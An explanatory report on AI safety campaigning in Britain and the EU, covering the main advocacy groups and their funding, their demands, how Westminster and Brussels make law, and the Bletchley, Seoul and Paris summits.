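# AI safety advocacy in the United Kingdom and the European Union

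## Who campaigns for AI safety law in Britain and the EU, and what do they want?

Charities, campaign groups and think tanks in the United Kingdom and the European Union are campaigning for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In Brussels, this advocacy developed around the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. In Britain, it increased after the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. By late 2026 the EU had a law covering these systems, which campaigners in Brussels are trying to keep and see enforced. Britain had no such law, although the Labour Party had promised one in its 2024 manifesto, and campaigners in London are trying to get one passed.

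"AI safety" is a loose term. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) uses it to mean ways of reducing AI's potential risks. Rough adds that people disagree about what those risks are, how likely they are and what to do about them.

The other terms are defined a little more firmly. "Frontier AI" is the usual British name for the most capable general AI models at a given time. EU law uses a wider category, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. Within this category, the AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the high-impact capabilities of the most powerful models.

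"Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human abilities across most fields. It is hypothetical, and Rough describes a continuing debate over whether anyone could build it or control it. *Superintelligent AI*, by the London campaign group ControlAI, defines it by power instead of intellect, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". In Brussels, "civil society" means groups that are neither companies nor public bodies, such as charities, consumer bodies and unions.

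### The catastrophic-risk groups

Some campaigners worry mainly about very large-scale disasters, including human extinction. ControlAI is the most single-minded of them. Andrea Miotti founded it in October 2023, and it runs as a non-profit company in Britain with a sister body in the United States. Its staff brief lawmakers individually and then ask them to sign a public statement, which more than 125 British lawmakers have done. The German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists donations as its main income, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its backers. In Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the group invites individuals considering donations of $100,000 or more to get in touch, and explains that it has no means of taking small ones. Its leaders estimate that $50 million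 a year would give them about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, though they admit that the figure comes mostly from gut feeling.

PauseAI runs the street campaigns. Its legal entity is a Dutch foundation established in February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, and it has chapters in many countries. The small British chapter organises marches, letters and events in Parliament. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), the chapter's director counts about 20 volunteers who put in more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked. The international movement ran on under $600,000 in donations over three years, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

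The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit with a team in Brussels. It publishes a widely used website and newsletter on the AI Act. Its job advertisement *EU Policy Advocate/Lead* shows that its EU work is now directed at legal research to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI. The institute's *Finances* puts its 2025 spending at $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. The institute refuses money from governments and AI companies.

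The last two organisations on this side are quieter. The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in the US and Europe, writes policy papers and talks to officials. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) shows the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings with the Commission. It shows no lobbying budget, because since 2021 the EU has not required non-commercial bodies to declare one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank on extreme risks, from engineered diseases as well as AI. Its best-documented backer is the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a recommended grant of £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million more to match what the centre raised elsewhere.

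A few people who made fortunes in technology therefore fund much of this work, and some are involved with more than one group. Tallinn, for example, has backed ControlAI and sits on the Future of Life Institute's board. Critics often raise this dependence on a few wealthy people. It is a real weakness for groups that claim to speak for the public, but a different one from taking money from the companies they want to regulate.

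### The rights and consumer groups

The other campaigners focus on people whom AI systems already affect, such as job applicants, benefit claimants, shoppers and people walking past police cameras. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of digital rights organisations, coordinates joint positions and open letters. Foundation grants provide most of its funding. BEUC, also in Brussels, represents national consumer organisations. It lobbies on the wording of laws and takes complaints to regulators, and its members' fees and EU grants fund it. Corporate Europe Observatory investigates lobbying, using registers and requests for official documents to trace how companies influence EU law. Foundations supply most of its money.

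The Ada Lovelace Institute in London publishes research on how AI and data affect society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up and remains its main funder. Open Rights Group is a membership organisation, funded by supporters and grants, that campaigns on surveillance, privacy and free expression.

These groups also depend on philanthropy, but their funding is more ordinary and less secure. *Funding landscape review* (2023), from the European AI & Society Fund, a Brussels grant-maker, looked at the public-interest groups the fund supports. Only one reported accepting corporate donations. Most wanted core funding over several years, because relying on project money meant that some could offer staff only short-term contracts. The sums have grown since then. The fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports pledges of €10 million in 18 months. That is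 about a quarter of what the Future of Life Institute alone spent in 2025, although the fund is only one of several sources of money.

### Common ground, and the quarrel over extinction

Both camps distrust voluntary promises. They want developers to have legal duties, and someone other than the developer to check that those duties are met. ControlAI's statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which approaches the subject from the rights side, made a broader demand in September 2026. It wants a comprehensive AI bill and a new statutory oversight regime, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026).

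The campaign groups disagree about how much weight to give extinction. ControlAI says that if its staff spend time pushing topics such as "job loss" or "AI ethics", "we consider this a failure". Miotti and colleagues defend this position by arguing that stopping superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so governments will look for half-measures, and only a clear understanding that human survival is at stake can overcome that temptation. They think a public that merely dislikes AI would settle for weak laws on other matters. They cite environmentalism as a warning, saying that the movement took in every grievance and lost sight of its goal.

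Rights advocates describe the problem differently. The European AI & Society Fund says on its Idealist page that governments and the tech industry shape AI with too little concern for the people it affects, which can lead to technologies that "entrench inequality, exacerbate social injustice and undermine people's rights". These concerns don't depend on future AI systems. From this perspective, talk of extinction can seem to help the industry, because it draws lawmakers towards speculative dangers and away from harms they could act on now. The Future of Life Institute met this complaint early on in Brussels. According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report, some people feared that its focus on unlikely threats would distract from more pressing issues, though most agreed that it was effective.

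Part of this dispute is about probability. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and kill everyone will rank it above biased hiring software, and anyone who thinks it a fantasy will not. But part of it is about whether political attention is a fixed quantity, and here the evidence is thin on both sides. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. Yet the human rights committee made its call just as fears of extinction were filling the news, which hardly looks like crowding out. (Committee reports take months to prepare, so the timing may be chance.)

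PauseAI has tried to combine concern about extinction with concern about more immediate harms. Miller treats job losses and autonomous weapons as serious in themselves and as "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". In February 2026 his chapter marched past OpenAI's London offices with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the existing harms of AI. PauseAI estimated that about 300 people came and Pull the Plug estimated 500, with roughly equal numbers from each group. It was the largest protest yet held solely about AI's risks, so the street movement was still small.

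### What they ask for, from weakest to strongest

The mildest demand is that companies tell the public and the authorities what they have tested and what they found. PauseAI UK pressed for this in August 2025 with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. More than 60 British politicians signed it. They accused the company of breaking its AI safety commitments after it released a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without first giving the government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, access to it.

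Compulsory testing goes further than disclosure, which leaves companies to assess themselves. The Future Society is among the groups asking for such testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on a letter to EU leaders that the group signed with CeSIA and Pour Demain in November 2026. The signatories object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on evaluation results and computing power used. They also want the Commission to be ready to evaluate models itself and, if that fails, to fine a provider or take its model off the market.

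ControlAI helped draft an amendment, tabled by a cross-party group of MPs in March 2026, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The power is for use after something has gone badly wrong, and companies could keep building AI systems until then.

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to do so now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has taken up the cause in the Commons. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

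PauseAI's central demand is an international agreement to pause the most powerful systems. This is close to the ban, but an agency would oversee the pause and decide when it was safe to resume. The pause would not affect narrow tools, such as those for medical diagnosis.

Few groups seek only one kind of measure. PauseAI UK backs modest measures partly because they build its credibility when it argues for its larger demand. Rights groups also seek prohibitions, but on particular uses of AI rather than on a level of capability. EDRi, for example, campaigned for years against facial recognition in public places.

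### Why lobby London and Brussels about American companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, but the EU can regulate them because its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company developed it. This allowed the Commission to ask OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

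Britain has a smaller market than the EU but hosts more of the AI industry. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, and Miller says OpenAI and Anthropic have their second-largest offices in the country. The AI Security Institute is also there, with hundreds of safety researchers nearby.

ControlAI also wants Britain to set an example for other countries, because it does not think Britain could stop superintelligence alone. Its plan needs a first group of willing countries, and it expects each parliament that takes up the issue to make the next one easier to persuade. Britain and the EU can both raise the issue in international forums. Burnham has said he will put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and follow it with a global code, while the Commission is pursuing international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

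Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, objected that a pause would leave other nations to exploit the technology at Britain's expense. PauseAI replied in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it has never asked Britain to stop alone. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued instead in autumn 2026 that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way of training. John Buyers, a technology lawyer quoted by Breese, thought the minister was "overstating the position under English law": copyright owners can sue a developer, but that falls far short of a ban. Even if Narayan were right about what companies can build in Britain, he would not have answered the campaigners' main point, which is about what Britain could persuade other countries to do.

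### Timeline

- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, a few weeks after Miotti founds ControlAI.
- July and August 2024: Britain's new Labour government promises binding rules for the most powerful models; the AI Act enters into force.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply, shortly after the Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice on how to meet them.
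- November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act.
- March 2026: British MPs table an amendment for emergency powers to shut down AI systems.
- June 2026: The EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- September 2026: More than 70 MPs and peers ask Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government declines.
- November and December 2026: The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents; Britain still has no frontier AI law.

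## How do Westminster and Brussels make law, and where can campaigners press?

In Britain, a campaign that wants a law has to persuade the government, because ministers control most of the House of Commons' time and introduce almost all the bills that pass. No single body has that control in the EU. The Commission proposes a law, and then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on a text. Campaigners and their opponents therefore get more chances to change the wording in Brussels.

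### Westminster: working around the government's timetable

A British campaign's best outcome is a manifesto promise from the party that goes on to govern, followed by a bill in the King's Speech. The monarch reads the speech at the start of each parliamentary session, but ministers write it to set out the bills they intend to bring. By convention the House of Lords does not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, but no convention obliges ministers to write one. Labour made its promise on AI in 2024, yet Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, pointed out that the speech of 13 May 2026 still had no AI bill. Disappointed Labour MPs could do little, since voting down the speech would in effect be a vote of no confidence in their own government. The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* added that a new prime minister might change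 the programme. Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer by September, which gave campaigners a second chance to press for a bill without an election.

A private member's bill lets a backbencher propose a law without the government. MPs and peers introduced 2,516 of them between 2010 and 2024, but only 110 became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Each session, 20 MPs win a ballot that puts their bills at the front of the queue. Three-quarters of the 110 were ballot bills, and five were bills that began in the Lords. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP speaks for ten minutes in favour of a bill, and one opponent may reply for the same time. That gives a campaign a hearing in the main chamber, but only five Ten Minute Rule bills became law in those 14 years.

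Even a ballot bill has to be debated on a Friday, when most MPs are in their constituencies. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) explains that one or two opponents can talk until 2.30pm, when the debate stops and the bill goes back into the queue. To force a decision, supporters need 100 MPs to vote for ending the debate. Bills that the House has not reached by 2.30pm can advance only if nobody objects, and the government often does. The government can also block a bill that involves public spending, because the bill needs a "money resolution" before a committee can go through its clauses, and only the government can propose one. A bill to set up an AI regulator would almost certainly need a money resolution.

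In the 1960s, private members' bills legalised abortion and decriminalised homosexuality. The scholars Alex Brazier and Ruth Fox, cited by the Institute for Government, say large reforms later became less common in these bills partly because governments grew more willing to offer free votes on contentious social questions in government time. Today a backbencher's bill is mostly a way to put pressure on ministers. This can work, as it did in 2018 when a single MP blocked a popular bill against "upskirting" (secretly taking photographs under someone's clothes) and the government then introduced its own, though ministers already supported the change.

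The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. Sobel wanted to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that such bills seldom become law but can raise awareness. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), ministers did not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

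### Amendments, questions and committees

A new clause to a government bill doesn't have to compete for debating time on Fridays, as private members' bills do, because the bill already has parliamentary time. The clause has to fit the bill's scope, so a campaign about superintelligence proposed rules for data centres in a bill on cyber security. Groups can start early by proposing amendments in written evidence, as PauseAI UK (2026) did when a Commons committee took evidence on that bill in early 2026. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page lists nearly 40 submissions, including some from Open Rights Group, Microsoft and the trade body techUK.

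MPs debated Sobel's clause on emergency shutdown powers on 16 June 2026. Two other Labour MPs spoke in support, and Sobel did not ask for a vote (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2026). He would very probably have lost, since MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, by margins of between 84 and 178 votes (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

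Narayan, the AI minister, replied to Sobel in the House that the bill already let ministers give orders to a regulated company if a compromised network, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Such an order could require the company to stop using an AI model and isolate it. The bill did not change, but campaigners now had a minister's account of what its powers covered, and they could test that account when the bill reached the Lords.

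Amendments do better in the Lords, where no party has a majority. In 2025 peers led by Baroness Kidron repeatedly added transparency rules on AI and copyright to a data bill, and for five weeks the Commons kept removing them. But if the Lords insist on an amendment after the Commons have rejected it twice, the whole bill can fall. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), a minister warns peers that they would also lose new offences against intimate deepfakes and help for bereaved parents. The peers eventually gave way. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) reports that they were left with a duty on the government to produce an economic impact assessment within nine months, which was a gain, but far less than Kidron had asked for.

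Peers also table "probing" amendments, which they don't expect to pass, to make a minister explain what a bill means. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains one in which Kidron asks whether the cyber bill's definition of a digital service includes large language models and chatbots.

Questions and short debates in the Lords serve a similar purpose without any legal text. A minister has to reply, and no vote follows. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an exchange from 16 July in which a minister, asked about AI legislation, pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill". That reply may mean that a frontier AI law was not imminent.

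Select committees, groups of backbenchers that examine a department or a subject, can work on an issue for longer. They accept written evidence from anyone and question ministers in public. The government normally replies to their reports within about two months but can reject every recommendation. Their chairs still have some influence. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, used one of its reports to press Narayan about dependence on American cloud companies. She dropped her own amendments in return for his assurance that he would work with her committee on risks from particular technologies.

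Ministers settle most policy before Parliament sees a bill, so meeting one may be worth more than any of this. Companies get far more of these meetings than campaigners do. A post co-written by the Effective Altruism Forum user lgonza reports at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments. The post's writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they concede that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by how they counted.

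### Brussels: from proposal to trilogue

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It consults outsiders and assesses the likely effects before it publishes a proposal, so campaigners can get involved while officials are still deciding what problem the law should solve. The Council and the Parliament then each prepare their own version of the proposal. For the AI Act this took more than two years, with the Council agreeing its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023.

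In the Council, officials from the 27 governments go through the text article by article. They refer any points they cannot settle to their ambassadors, and then to ministers. A campaign group with no contacts in national capitals has little influence over these negotiations.

The European Parliament is more open. The committee in charge names one member as "rapporteur" to draft its position, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Any member can table amendments. No government commands a majority, so coalitions can change from one article to the next. A member with a few assistants and hundreds of amendments to read may welcome well-drafted text from outside.

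Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's version and one for the compromise. Drafts leak, and a group that already knows the negotiators can suggest wording during the talks. Other groups have to rely on open letters and the press. Once the negotiators reach a deal, the Parliament and the Council vote on it.

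### Could France, Germany and Italy block a law?

The Council of the European Union passes a law if at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Even when large countries object, a blocking minority must include at least four states, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*.

Suppose that Germany, France and Italy vote against a measure and everyone else votes for it. The 24 supporters are 89% of the states, so they easily meet the first condition. Using the 2026 population shares in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), the three opponents hold:

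18.47% + 15.18% + 13.19% = 46.84%

That leaves the supporters with 53.16% of the population, well short of the 65% required. The measure still passes, because the population condition does not apply when fewer than four states oppose a measure.

The proposal fails if Malta, with 0.13% of the EU's population, also votes against it or abstains.

These sums mattered in November 2023, when the three governments issued a joint paper opposing binding rules for what negotiators then called foundation models. The shares have hardly changed since. The 2023 figures come from Agence Europe's *Updated population figures of EU Member States for calculation of qualified majority* (2022). The figures for 2024, the year the EU adopted the AI Act, come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023).

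| Year | Germany | France | Italy | The three together | The other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.59% | 15.16% | 13.32% | 47.07% | 52.93% |
| 2024 | 18.72% | 15.11% | 13.25% | 47.08% | 52.92% |
| 2026 | 18.47% | 15.18% | 13.19% | 46.84% | 53.16% |

So the three could not block the Act alone, but they needed only one more government, of any size. Supporters of binding rules therefore had to hold all the other 24. SIEPS's *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* describes a strong culture of consensus, in which the Council makes most decisions without a formal vote. This also strengthened the three, because whoever chairs the Council would hesitate to let its three most populous members be outvoted on a law that their own authorities would have to help enforce.

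### What the EU decides after a law passes

Much of the substance of an EU law is decided after the law is adopted, which a British campaigner might not expect. The AI Act bans "harmful" manipulation, for example, and the Commission then had to publish guidelines with legal explanations and practical examples of the Act's prohibitions. It published separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but companies and regulators use them every day. The code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models, and outsiders could help draft it.

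Technical standards are harder for campaigners to follow. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general duties on high-risk systems into detailed specifications. A company that meets a standard the EU has formally recognised can presume it has met the matching legal duty. The drafting takes years of specialist meetings, which companies can pay staff to attend but groups funded by short project grants often can't.

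The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce them for most other AI systems. Even a strict duty can have little effect if the responsible body lacks the staff or the will to investigate.

The EU can also amend the law itself, as it did with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Campaigners mostly saw the omnibus as a threat, but it also added a prohibited practice. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026.

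### Collecting names or supplying text

These procedures explain much of the difference between the campaigns. ControlAI collects parliamentarians' names because a British backbencher has little power to change a law but some power to embarrass a government. Each signature shows ministers that the issue has support in their own party or among their opponents, and makes it a little safer for the next MP to sign. According to lgonza, 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster by May 2026, but only about half of them were in the Commons. Even if all those MPs had turned up on a Friday, they would have had fewer than half the 100 votes needed to close a debate.

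In 1978 the political scientist Wyn Grant divided British pressure groups into insiders, whom officials consult regularly, and outsiders, who cannot get that status or don't want it. Most of the AI companies are insiders. PauseAI, which organises marches, is fairly clearly an outsider. ControlAI is harder to place because it briefs politicians privately and professionally, but most of those politicians don't write government bills.

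For Brussels, Pieter Bouwen's 2002 work on corporate lobbying offers a better guide. Bouwen treats access as an exchange in which institutions let in lobbyists who can supply information they need. The Commission, which drafts proposals with a fairly small staff, has most use for technical expertise. Bouwen was writing about businesses, but the same reasoning applies to a campaign group that can explain how to test a model and put the answer into legal language. It also suggests why a long list of supporters counts for less in Brussels. A member of the European Parliament can already table an amendment and may well win the vote on it, but needs a good text and the arguments to defend it.

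British and Brussels groups differ in emphasis, since ControlAI also drafts bills and Brussels groups also sign open letters. But a British group that got its law passed could expect to shrink or move on to the next country, while a Brussels group has to keep its lawyers and technical staff to work on the guidelines and standards, and then on the next attempt to amend the AI Act.

### What the lobbying registers reveal

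Britain's statutory register covers only consultant lobbyists, who are paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on someone else's behalf. They must name their clients each quarter but don't have to disclose what they discussed or what the client paid. lgonza and the co-author found 12 AI organisations in the register with hired lobbyists, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon with three firms each and Google with two. Organisations that lobby only through their own employees, such as ControlAI, do not appear. Departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings, the source of the 530 figure, but MPs do not have to disclose theirs.

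The EU's Transparency Register is broader, covering companies' own lobbyists as well as consultancies, charities and think tanks. Registrants report how many people they employ on lobbying and which laws they are trying to influence. Commercial lobbyists also have to estimate their spending. Commissioners and senior officials are supposed to meet only registered organisations, and the Commission publishes those meetings. The count of The Future Society's lobbyists comes from this register, and the British one would not provide a comparable figure. But organisations supply their own figures, and a company that lobbies the German government in Berlin about a Council vote need not record the conversation in the EU register.

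## What did campaigners get from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits?

International summits gave campaigners a chance to press many governments and companies at once, without waiting for legislation. The three held between November 2023 and February 2025 produced a British testing institute, some strong official warnings about catastrophe, and promises from companies. None of the texts was legally binding, and most of those warnings had disappeared by the third summit.

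### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government kept the first summit small. Its organiser, Matt Clifford, said the size of the venue limited attendance to 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The guests came from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the EU and the leading AI companies. In *UK*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 counted only "a very few selected representatives from civil society". The Future of Life Institute was among them, according to its *FLI AI Action Summit Recommendations* (2024). It had sent the organisers a draft declaration and, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, urged governments to intervene, with "hard law where appropriate".

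Most rights groups and unions were left out of the Bletchley summit. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, coordinated an open letter to Sunak. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the main American and European union federations. They objected to both the guest list and the subject. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, they called the summit a "closed-door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks. They also pointed out that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, its policy manager Abby Burke said public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale". The TUC's Kate Bell wanted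 a say for workers whom AI systems were already helping to hire and fire.

The three organisers made their case at the AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October. Other public talks that week ran under the name AI Fringe, and Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) collected recordings and transcripts. People who had not been invited to the summit could address an audience at these events, but they had no part in the negotiations.

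PauseAI went to Bletchley on the first day of the summit. It wanted governments to stop companies from training "potentially world-ending AI models" and asked the companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle (PauseAI, 2023). The delegates probably heard little of this. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, described high metal fences and roadblocks that kept a reporter at a distance.

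ControlAI, then a few weeks old, chose a narrower target: the "responsible scaling policies" that several AI companies were promoting. In such a policy, a developer sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. ControlAI thought these policies would let companies keep building more powerful models while appearing cautious. It hired a truck to circle Parliament Square and published a YouGov poll. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, reported that 60% of the poll's respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out what ControlAI wanted instead of voluntary commitments, including a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on training.

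In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI later took credit for keeping scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué and for Sunak's refusal to use the term. The communiqué does leave them out, but it doesn't endorse any other specific company policy either, so the omission is weak evidence that the campaign worked. A minister also told the UK Parliament that Britain had used the run-up to the summit to encourage leading developers to publish their safety policies.

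*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not. It lists cyber security, biotechnology and loss of human control among its concerns. China and the United States both signed it, which helped campaigners who had struggled to get such fears taken seriously. But the governments only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and they agreed that their approaches to regulation might differ. Rights groups got a paragraph calling issues of fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but the programme of work that follows is devoted to frontier AI.

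Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test advanced models. Ten governments and the EU discussed testing with ten companies on the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety". The institute is the best evidence for that view, because it gave the British state technical knowledge it had lacked. Four big developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

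### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit. Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists representatives of 20 national governments, the European Commission, the UN, universities, civil society groups and large AI companies. PauseAI protested in 13 countries about a week beforehand, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). In London its supporters stood outside the technology ministry.

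What they got was a more detailed set of promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, and others joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. By the next summit, in France, each company had to publish a safety framework that would:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
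- explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one, which in the extreme meant not developing or deploying the model at all.

The companies also promised to assess risks before deployment, be open about how they carried out the commitments, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models. They could withhold information that was dangerous to release or too commercially sensitive. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the text contains no penalty for breaking the commitments.

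This was a defeat for ControlAI, whatever it had achieved at Bletchley, because the promised frameworks were much the same kind of document as the scaling policies it had campaigned against. *Common Elements*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, identified three developers whose published policies already had the required parts, including Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risk, including the risk that a model could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have answered the complaint that companies were assessing their own safety. The governments hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

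### PauseAI holds Google to its promise

PauseAI had no part in writing the Seoul commitments, but it used them the next year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Its product head for Gemini called the release "experimental". When Fortune published *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) on 9 April, Google had not answered the magazine's questions about whether AISI had tested the model. Google published a short report 22 days after the release, and on 28 April it added a longer document that mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

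On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three requests: that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state which governments and independent testers had examined each model, and when. PauseAI acknowledged that its real goal was a moratorium on frontier development, but at the protest it asked only that Google keep its promises.

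Volunteers then emailed their representatives, and on 29 August the same requests went to Demis Hassabis in an open letter. Press reports gave 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, only 14 of them MPs. Another 22 were members of the House of Lords, and 27 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories covered a wide political range, from the Greens' Siân Berry to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, probably because the letter didn't ask anyone to endorse a pause.

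Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". A spokesperson said its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company told TIME that three of the outside testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that AISI had received the model only after its public release.

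Whether Google broke its promise depends on which promise is meant. The companies never agreed to publish a report on the day of release, and they agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* therefore alleges a breach of the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. The group had a stronger case on the promise to explain how governments were involved, since Google declined to answer that question in April and answered it only five months after the release. Google had also made a more precise pledge at the White House in 2023, to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art. But British parliamentarians had a better claim to enforce a promise made at a summit their own government had co-hosted.

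### Paris, February 2025

By the time of that dispute, the summits had already turned away from safety. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, invited participants from more than 100 countries, and widened the programme to public services, work, culture, trust and global governance. This was much closer to what the unions had wanted in 2023. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", said his AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, quoted in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025).

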